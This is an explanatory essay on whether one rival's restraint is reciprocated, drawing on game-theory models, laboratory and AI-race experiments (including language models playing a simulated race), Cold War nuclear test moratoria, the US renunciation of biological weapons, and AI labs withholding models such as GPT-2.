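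In one model, two states make a pact under which the laggard does no research. Each time the front-runner makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, both abandon it for good and the laggard is free to race. The laggard gives up its chance of the prize but gets useful knowledge without paying for research. The front-runner loses exclusive use of its older discoveries but no longer has to fear being overtaken. Accidents also become rarer, because only one state is experimenting.

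A pact may be possible only when the lead is a certain size. In one numerical example, both states accept it if the front-runner is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more, the front-runner prefers to keep its knowledge, because the laggard is unlikely to overtake it. By the same reasoning, a front-runner that is three discoveries ahead could make its promise to share believable by pausing until the lead is two. If it paused until the lead was one, the laggard would no longer accept the pact.

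Higher stakes can make agreement easier. In this illustration, if the harm from losing the race falls from 4 to 1, no pact is possible at any distance. The laggard would be willing to give up the prize, but the front-runner no longer fears losing enough to share anything. The pact also fails if ordinary AI discoveries are too valuable, because both states then want to do their own research and keep the results.

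The front-runner can also pay the laggard money to stop research, but sometimes only sharing knowledge works. A laggard that stops research falls further behind with each of the front-runner's discoveries. Eventually it is no longer a threat, and the front-runner can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will return to the race while it is still a threat. This gives the front-runner less reason to start paying, so the deal may never begin. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the front-runner for breaking its promise.

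Either state might still cheat. The laggard could do research in secret while collecting the front-runner's discoveries, and the front-runner could hide its newest work. Stafford and Trager find parameter values for which a pact survives even if the front-runner cannot observe the laggard's research, particularly if the transformative technology is far off or accidents are common and harmful. An accident would reveal the laggard's secret work and end the sharing. In a separate version of the model, the laggard cannot see the front-runner's discoveries, and the front-runner shares one at fixed intervals. This pact can also survive, but it may collapse if the front-runner is unlucky and has no discovery to share, because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

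The paper's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty committed its members to sharing civilian nuclear technology. The first American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. States that could have built a bomb within about a decade wanted something in return, and the superpowers agreed to add provisions on peaceful nuclear energy. This fits the model's prediction that a front-runner will share more with laggards that are close enough to worry it.

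But the superpowers already had the weapon, so they were not risking the main prize by sharing. Stafford and Trager also report disagreement about how much the exchange mattered. They cite Swango, who argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and that it was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. Security guarantees also gave some states a reason to do without nuclear weapons. Some studies find that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek a bomb, since much of the knowledge is useful for both.

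## Laboratory experiments with first and second movers

Experimenters can ask a follower what it would do if the first mover raced instead of holding back, which nobody can observe outside a laboratory. In experiments with the sequential prisoner's dilemma, participants play for money and choose between cooperating, which is the restrained option, and defecting. Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022), in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, asked every second mover what they would do if the first mover cooperated and what they would do if the first mover defected. The difference between the two answers shows how much of the follower's restraint depends on the first mover's.

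### How often followers return restraint

Of 138 US residents recruited online for the experiment, 106 finished. Each played eight versions of the game in both roles and learned no results until the end, when a random draw decided which version counted for payment. If both players cooperated, each got $5 in every version. If both defected, each got $2 or $4. If the second mover defected after the first cooperated, the second mover got $6 or $8 and the first got between $0.20 and $1.80.

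On average across the eight games, 38 per cent of second movers cooperated only if the first mover did, 45 per cent always defected, 12 per cent always cooperated, and 5 per cent did the opposite of the first mover. The first mover's cooperation therefore raised the second movers' rate of cooperation by 33 percentage points, from 17 to 50 per cent, even though a second mover who cared only about money would never cooperate.

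Second movers were less likely to return cooperation when exploiting a cooperator paid more. When mutual defection paid $4, raising the reward for exploitation from $6 to $8 cut the share of conditional cooperators from 44 to 27 per cent in one pair of games and from 48 to 35 per cent in another. When mutual defection paid $2, the same increase cut the share by only 3 or 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Second movers were also somewhat more likely to return cooperation when defecting would cost the first mover more.

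This is roughly what one would expect if second movers dislike ending up far ahead of someone who has treated them well. In the game with the most conditional cooperation, a second mover who defected gained $1 and ended up $5.60 ahead of the first mover. They would refrain if each dollar of that gap bothered them as much as losing 18 cents. In the game with the least conditional cooperation, a second mover who defected gained $3 and ended up $6.20 ahead, so each dollar of the gap had to bother them as much as losing 48 cents.

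Only 13 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally in all eight games, and another 13 per cent always defected. The other 74 per cent changed their strategy at least once, so a rival that has matched another's restraint before may not do so again when it has more to gain by racing.

People who choose partly at random could produce a similar pattern, since they may make more mistakes when mistakes cost less. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, addresses this possibility with a second study in which participants played 64 games. The study jointly estimated how randomly each person chose and how much they cared about others. Most gave real weight to the other player's earnings.

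*The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Clark and Sefton, 2001), an earlier experiment with British and American participants, also found that the first mover's choice influenced cooperation more than any other factor tested, and that second movers reciprocated less as doing so became more expensive. In one treatment, Clark and Sefton doubled the payoff for exploiting a cooperator. Gächter and colleagues point out that mutual cooperation then no longer gave the pair its highest combined earnings. Some second movers may have defected for that reason, and not only to get the larger payoff. The eight later games avoid this problem.

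Cooperation also declined as Clark and Sefton's participants played again, each time with a new partner. Disappointment with earlier partners can explain at most part of this decline, because in the eight-game experiment conditional cooperation fell by about 2 points from one game to the next before anyone had learned what others had done.

When the same two people play each other repeatedly, a second mover may also cooperate to keep the first mover cooperating. Experimenters can separate this motive from kindness by asking what second movers would do in a round everyone knows is the last, and they find that most cooperation in such games is strategic.

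Whether the first mover gained by cooperating depended on the payoff from mutual defection. Suppose second movers respond at the average rates above and exploiting a cooperator pays $6. If mutual defection pays $2 and the exploited player gets $0.90, the first mover earns $2.95 on average by cooperating and $2.68 by defecting. If mutual defection pays $4 and the exploited player gets $1.80, the first mover earns $3.40 by cooperating and $4.34 by defecting. With the same willingness to reciprocate, restraint is therefore profitable only if racing together is bad enough.

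Some first movers cooperate even when they expect to earn less by doing so. In *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007) asked participants what they expected of each other. Given those beliefs, about 80 per cent of first movers made a choice that would earn them the most, was consistent with a theory of reciprocity, or both. Almost all the rest were kinder than the theory could explain. Hoel's climate model assumes that the country that cuts emissions first has an extra motive of this kind.

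### Leading by example

In a public-good game, each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, let one member of a group of four contribute before the others. Groups with such a leader contributed more than groups whose members all chose at once, and they contributed even more if the leader could also exclude somebody from the group. It made no significant difference whether one person led throughout or the members took turns.

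A leader can gain by contributing more, but the followers gain more than the leader does. Suppose that each unit in the fund returns 0.4 units to each of four members. A leader who contributes one more unit loses 0.6 if nobody responds, and breaks even if each of the three followers adds half a unit. Everyone gets the same share of the fund, so a leader who contributes five units more than a follower ends up with five units less. In such experiments, leaders usually contribute more than followers and therefore earn less. That may be why only a minority of the groups in the experiment by Güth and colleagues managed to appoint a leader when they could choose to, even though groups with leaders did much better.

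Emissions are closer to a public bad, an activity that benefits whoever does it and harms everyone. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (Moxnes and van der Heijden, 2003), participants could invest in such a project. When a leader set a good example, followers invested 13 per cent less in the project than they did without a leader. The effect is small, but it goes in the opposite direction from the offset in Hoel's model. A leader who holds back more than the others still earns less than they do.

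Followers are less generous in some games. Gächter and co-authors studied a public-good game in which theory predicts that one player will contribute and the other will free ride. When the predicted free rider was the second mover, second movers did free ride. But when it was the first mover, second movers often refused to make up the shortfall, even though refusing cost them money. They punished selfish first movers but did not reward generous ones. A selfish first mover therefore earns less than theory predicts, but a first mover that shows restraint in a game like this should not expect to be rewarded for it.

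In all these experiments, a follower might copy a leader out of fairness or because the leader knows something the follower doesn't. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games*, separated the two explanations with a two-player game. Each player could keep a unit worth 1 or contribute it, and a contributed unit paid each player 0, 0.75 or 1.5, with equal probability. At 0.75, contributing helps the pair but costs the contributor money.

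If only the leader knows the value and the follower can't see its choice, a selfish follower keeps its unit, because it expects 0.75 from contributing and gets 1 from keeping. If the follower sees the leader contribute, it can rule out a value of zero. The two remaining values average 1.125, so the follower contributes too. When the true value is 0.75, the leader then earns 1.5 instead of the 1 it would get if both kept their units. When the value is zero, the leader has no reason to mislead the follower, because it would earn nothing from either contribution.

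The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Contributions rose when followers could see the choice of a leader who had private information, but seeing the choice made no such difference when both players knew the value. Leadership in this experiment worked by informing followers, as an early cut does in some climate models, and there was little sign of reciprocity. In the experiment by Güth and colleagues, followers already knew what the fund would return, so the leader's example must have influenced them in some other way. They may have cared about fairness or wanted to keep the leader contributing in later rounds.

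### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play rival companies in a version of the race that Han and colleagues had earlier modelled. As in the model, the players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development in each round, and Unsafe moved a company forward one and a half steps instead of one. Both players then saw the choices, earnings and state of the race. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

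Each round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But the winner, unlike the loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

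The table shows what a player would earn on average if each player made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Against a Safe rival | Against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | Safe 59, Unsafe 109.4 | Safe 5.4, Unsafe 61.2 |
| 60 per cent | Safe 59, Unsafe 48.6 | Safe 5.4, Unsafe 27.2 |
| 90 per cent | Safe 59, Unsafe 12.2 | Safe 5.4, Unsafe 6.8 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, each player does best to match the other, as in an assurance game. However, players can change course during the race. Against a rival that is certain to stay Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that choice has a 6.7 per cent risk of causing a setback and earns about 103 units on average, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. Unconditional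 restraint is therefore easy to exploit in this game, even when choosing Unsafe every round would earn less than staying Safe.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The overall rate was 58 per cent.

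Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a participant's taste for gambles to predict Unsafe play. They added the 10 per cent treatment after seeing the earlier results. Unsafe play was significantly more common in that treatment in a simple comparison, but the treatments ran at different times with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69 per cent of participants in the 10 per cent treatment and 23 per cent in the 60 per cent treatment. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in Unsafe play was no longer significant.

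The findings most relevant to early restraint come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their planned tests had failed. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, which means that a rival's restraint tended to go with more restraint in the next round. In the most detailed model, if a player had last chosen Safe and had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe choice would raise that chance to about 65 per cent. The model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives a smaller rise, to about 57 per cent, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

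It is harder to say whether one caused the other, because both players were people and each player's choice depended on everything that had happened before, including what that player had done to provoke the rival. A computer-controlled rival that chose Safe or Unsafe at random would settle the question.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. In one of the two most detailed models, a one-step lead would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 per cent. The other model, which leaves out the player's first-round choice, gives a similar estimate, but it is not statistically significant. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead no longer had this effect, and the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore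 offers some support for the idea that players who are behind take more risks, but not enough to predict how they would respond when the leader slows down.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player game against copies of themselves, in 30 races per model. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human rate of 56 per cent. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Human players varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies.

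Pham and colleagues then estimated which facts about the race best predicted a player's next choice. The rival's last choice accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people and 51 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4 per cent for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was. A first mover's restraint might therefore influence one model and barely affect another.

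Claude Opus 5 also seemed to respond strongly to its rival, at 43 per cent, but both players were reacting to the maximum risk. Each chose Unsafe almost every time when that risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because the rival was a copy of the same model, their choices matched without either having to respond to the other. Anyone who looked only at the matching choices would have mistaken this common shock for reciprocation.

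The models' apparent responses to their position in the race are similarly hard to interpret. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When its instructions described it as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players that often choose Unsafe move faster and so are more likely to lead. In the human data, winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, but this does not show that winning made them careless, since choosing Unsafe may have helped them win.

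It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A smaller model that was not among the seven, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Among the models that played, changing the description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised Unsafe play by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that used such a model for advice on a rival's pause could get opposite advice after small changes in how it described itself.

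### Stakes, organisations and the order of moves

The sums in these experiments were small. The race prize was £2, and the largest gain from exploiting a cooperator in the eight-game study was $3. Participants reciprocated less as the temptation grew, which suggests that companies with billions at stake would return restraint less often. But they reciprocated more when exploiting the first mover would cause a larger loss, and that loss would grow with the stakes too. The eight games varied the temptation relative to the reward for cooperating, which stayed at $5, so they give little indication of what happens when all the payoffs grow together.

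The participants in these experiments decided alone and for themselves. A chief executive who reciprocates a rival's restraint gives up other people's money and may have to defend the decision to a board, and a minister may have to defend it to voters. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, groups that decide together usually cooperate less than individuals do. But organisations have lawyers, reputations and records of past dealings, which can make a conditional promise easier to keep and to check.

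Like the model by Han and colleagues, the race game leaves out shared disasters, since a setback hurts only the careless player. It also has no first mover in the strict sense, because the players choose at the same time and see each other's restraint only after committing to their own choice for the round. Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, compared moving at the same time with moving in turn in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is theoretically sustainable under the same conditions in both, but a player who moves second can see whether their partner has cooperated and doesn't have to gamble on it. In the experiment, moving in turn raised cooperation by about 40 percentage points when the incentives to cooperate were intermediate, and made little difference when they were very weak or very strong.

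A race in which one company visibly chose first in each round might therefore produce more Safe play than Fernández Domingos and Han observed. But the increase could be smaller than in the repeated dilemma, where a player who cooperates and gets exploited loses one round's earnings and can start afresh in the next. In the race, an exploited company also falls half a step behind, and it can catch up only by choosing Unsafe in a later round when its rival chooses Safe.

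## Nuclear test moratoria and the renunciation of biological weapons

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each stopped testing nuclear weapons at times when the other was free to continue, and in 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons. A nuclear test shows whether a new warhead design works, so a state that stopped alone risked falling behind. But large tests scatter fallout or shake the ground, so each side could usually tell whether the other had stopped too.

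### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. The United States and Britain kept testing at first, but the announcement put the American government under great political pressure, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary (Burr and Montford, 2003). On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to begin on 31 October. All three countries carried out more tests that autumn, ending with Soviet tests in early November. None of them tested again until September 1961.

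The Soviet halt probably hastened Eisenhower's offer, but he had other reasons to make it. Public alarm about fallout had been growing for years, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had also advised that by the end of 1958 the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon, so stopping would preserve its lead. American analysts thought the Soviet Union saw a ban as a way to keep other countries from building bombs while giving up little itself.

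It was less clear whether a ban could be policed. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The governments never agreed on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site, so each country had to rely on its own instruments. American officials then announced that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. They were wrong, because the US Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The Air Force's work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years, during which the mistake helped opponents of a ban.

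The Soviet Union announced on 31 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing and did so the next day. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in a confrontation over Berlin and under pressure from his military. France, an American ally, had also begun testing in 1960. Khrushchev later wrote that foreign inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position", which helps explain why he refused inspections and wanted more tests.

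Over the next three months, the Soviet Union conducted 31 tests and exploded the largest nuclear bomb in history, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union broke the moratorium. Everyone could see the violation, and the United States did retaliate, but a threat to resume testing deters less if carrying it out takes that long.

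### Kennedy's suspension and Osgood's proposal

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for one side to start reducing tension without waiting for a treaty. A government would announce a small concession in advance, explain that it was part of a wider plan, and carry it out on schedule. It would invite the rival to make a concession but not demand one, so the opening steps were unconditional. Each step had to be small enough to leave the government able to defend itself and retaliate. If the rival reciprocated, the next step could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the government would resist that particular move and then return to the plan.

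President Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963 looked like a trial of whether one side's early restraint could change its rival's incentives. He said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August, the American, Soviet and British governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Washington and Moscow had also agreed on a direct communications link. According to Russia Matters, the two countries then each announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear material for weapons, along with modest troop withdrawals in Central Europe, without negotiating the details.

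The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the episode "The Kennedy Experiment". The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* argues that the experiment worked. In its account, the Soviet Union reciprocated Kennedy's halt, and this led directly to the treaty.

Kennedy's suspension of tests cannot have brought about the high-level talks on a test ban, because he announced in the same speech that they would soon begin in Moscow, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister had prepared the way for the talks. The United States had also proposed a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963.

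Several things may have changed Khrushchev's mind. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, so it may have moved each of them independently. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China, which was preparing to test its own nuclear bomb. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate the Chinese. Kennedy's speech probably helped, since Khrushchev called it the best by any American president since Roosevelt. But he was praising a call for better relations, and the test suspension was only one part of it.

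The suspension also involved very little sacrifice. Both countries had completed large test series in 1962, and neither had tested in the atmosphere since that December. If the Soviet Union had tested there again, it could have tried out weapons too large to explode safely underground, but radioactive debris would have revealed the tests and the United States would have resumed its own.

Underground tests were harder to monitor than other tests and more valuable to continue. The Soviet Union would accept two or three inspections a year. The American government wanted eight to ten, although Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The treaty avoided this dispute by allowing underground tests, which became routine. The American military chiefs supported it only on conditions that included continued testing. The events of 1963 are therefore good evidence that rivals can quickly exchange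 small concessions once both want better relations. They are much weaker evidence about whether a first mover can win over a rival that still wants to race.

### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

On 29 July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, announced that Soviet nuclear testing would stop from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year. The halt would last longer if the United States joined. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* lists extensions in January, March and May 1986, and he announced another that August. The United States never joined. It conducted more than 20 tests during the halt, according to Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*. After an American test on 3 February 1987, the Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February.

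American officials said they could not verify a ban. Gorbachev tried to meet this objection in December 1985 by offering to admit American inspectors if the United States stopped testing, Time reported. That month, Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, a reason for testing that inspections could not remove.

Testing was also worth more to the United States than to the Soviet Union at the time. The United States was developing a new generation of missiles and a space-based missile defence. The Soviet Union had almost finished modernising its forces, and American officials believed it had carried out an unusual number of tests just before the halt. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had no more tests to do and that a joint halt would stop the United States from catching up. The Soviet government said in December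 1986 that it had made "serious sacrifices", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). But Reagan's suspicion had some basis, because a Soviet paper prepared for that year's Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could hold back American work on space weapons.

The way Gorbachev announced the Soviet test moratorium in 1985 did not help its credibility. He wrote to Reagan privately only a day before going public, which the American diplomat Jack Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when no agreement was expected. Khrushchev's sudden return to testing in 1961 also still made Soviet restraint harder to believe. Matlock recalled that many officials remembered it and were determined "never to be taken in again".

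The halt may have had slower effects. American and Soviet testing experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 the two countries began joint experiments in measuring each other's explosions. In 1990, they ratified two 1970s treaties limiting the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's halt contributed to all this by reviving the subject. But Reagan had already proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, six months before Gorbachev took office, so some of this might have happened without the halt. Bidgood and Revill also cite the political scientist Alan Collins, who argues that Gorbachev's persistence began to reduce Western distrust. Osgood hoped for this sort of effect, but the United States kept testing throughout the 18-month halt.

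### The halts of 1991 and 1992

The next Soviet test halt was part of a much faster exchange. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its ships, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

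Gorbachev's reply is one of the clearer cases of reciprocation, because records from Moscow show that the American offer influenced the decision. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev reported that many senior officials doubted the offer was genuine and needed persuading to respond. But both countries had largely finished modernising their arsenals, and one Soviet estimate put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles. Bush had acted partly because he feared that the Soviet government would lose control of its weapons after the failed coup in August.

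The United States gave up even less by halting nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had not tested since 24 October 1990, and its main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, had closed on 29 August 1991 after years of local protest. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. The United States conducted its last test on 23 September, and on 2 October Bush signed a law that stopped testing for nine months, allowed a limited number of tests after that, and banned them from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested.

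Bidgood and Revill cite von Hippel's *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) for the view that the Soviet halt prompted members of Congress to introduce the legislation. Bush opposed the limits but signed them because they were attached to a spending bill he wanted. If von Hippel is right, the Soviet halt worked by changing what Congress would vote for, without first changing the president's mind. The end of the Cold War also made new warheads less urgent, which may explain why a halt succeeded in 1992 after one had failed in 1986.

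President Clinton extended the American halt in nuclear testing in 1993 and kept to it even though China conducted seven tests between that October and July 1996. France resumed testing under a new president and conducted six tests in 1995 and 1996. Both countries could improve their warheads while the United States held back, and the approach of a permanent ban gave them a reason to hurry. The United States lost little by waiting, since it had already conducted more than 1,000 tests and was investing in computer simulation. Its restraint, with that of Russia and Britain, kept the treaty talks going long enough for China and France to finish testing and join the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

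### The moratorium in 2025 and 2026

The 1996 test ban treaty is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that 179 states had ratified it by the end of August 2026, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires had not, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that a foreign ministry spokeswoman said Russia had waited more than 20 years for the United States and was restoring the balance between them.

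On 29 October 2025, President Trump ordered American officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that he addressed the order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy runs nuclear tests, and that later statements by other officials did not clarify what he meant. The energy secretary said that the United States was not planning nuclear explosions "at this time" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). By mid-November 2026, neither the United States nor Russia had announced such an explosion.

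Trump's wording makes American restraint conditional on what others do, and he has accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny. The dispute concerns very small explosions, which other countries may not be able to detect. In a 2020 assessment reproduced by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, the State Department concluded that Russia had conducted experiments that released nuclear energy, but admitted that it did not know how many self-sustaining nuclear reactions Russia had set off in 2019, if any. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* notes that in 2015 a senior American official told Congress that only North Korea had tested in this century. If Russia has been cheating on this scale, it may have gained some knowledge that the United States has denied itself. But full American tests would probably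 harm the United States more. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect other countries to respond with their own tests and use them to catch up.

The United States has also been trying to make cheating easier to detect. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment in Nevada in which American scientists used ordinary explosives to imitate a nuclear test in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The physicist Edward Teller warned in 1958 that a country might hide tests by muffling them.

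Russia's moratorium is also conditional. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that Russia was keeping it but would respond if the United States or anyone else tested, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026). Because each country has threatened to respond to the other's tests, the moratorium could end if either wrongly concludes that the other has tested.

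### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence. He asked for nothing in return, though he hoped others would follow. His science advisers had told him the weapons were slow, unreliable in the field and hard to store. The United States could rely on nuclear weapons for retaliation, and it kept its chemical weapons. Nixon's government also worried that poorer states might acquire biological weapons, and faced protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

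The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in August 1970 American diplomats saw signs that it might accept a separate ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union proposed such a ban in March 1971. The two governments presented identical drafts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Bidgood and Revill credit Nixon's decision with building momentum for the treaty. They also note that worsening relations with China and economic strain may have made better relations with the United States more appealing to the Soviet Union.

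The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s, it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system that might have exposed it. Foreign governments could detect a large nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away, but they could not easily tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. A pause in AI training presents a similar verification problem.

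Historians' accounts suggest that many Soviet officials thought the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. The United States had publicly destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities, and had invited the Soviet health minister to visit one. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, conclude that Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers had access to all of this information. But Sergei Rogov, who directed a Moscow institute that studied the United States, said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States made matters worse with a deception operation that fed Soviet intelligence false reports of a continuing secret programme.

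If Soviet leaders believed that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, American restraint failed because they couldn't see that the programme had ended. But officials who had broken a treaty also had an obvious reason to say later that they had thought the other side was cheating. Soviet biologists stood to gain money and influence by promoting genetic engineering for military use, whatever the Americans were doing. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive mattered, or whether the Soviet programme would have been smaller if Nixon had kept American biological weapons.

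At least some Soviet officials seem to have sincerely disbelieved the American renunciation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that until he inspected the American programme's former sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's announcement, he had assumed the programme was continuing.

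## AI models withheld from release: GPT-2, the first Claude and Mythos

When an AI company withholds a finished model, it gives up sales but keeps what it learned from building it, and its staff can still use the model. Rivals often know the model exists because the company has announced it or published test results. But they can't try it, so they rely on the company's account of how good it is and why it was withheld. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic held back the first Claude quietly in 2022, and Claude Mythos very publicly in 2026.

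### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI at first published only a version about a twelfth of that size because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published a larger version in May, one about half the full size in August, and the full model on 5 November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

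OpenAI had described GPT-2's design and how it gathered the training text, so others could build their own versions. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and some of them also held back. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had made a full-size copy and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking with OpenAI and others, explaining that developers needed accepted habits of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. This looks like reciprocation, since he had meant to publish and gave OpenAI's own aim as his reason for stopping.

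Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, reached the opposite conclusion. On 22 August they published a full-size copy of GPT-2, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, and argued that anyone with bad intentions could do the same. OpenAI's restraint had therefore kept a model of this size from the public for about six months, although OpenAI took nearly nine to release its own.

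Staged publication did not become a norm. In October 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, Google published a language model called T5 all at once, in sizes up to 11 billion parameters. In 2020, instead of publishing GPT-3, OpenAI sold access to it through its own servers, which brought in money and let the company cut off people who misused the model. Several other companies later did the same, but they had commercial reasons to, so their choice is weak evidence that GPT-2 influenced them. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, but somebody leaked it within about a week.

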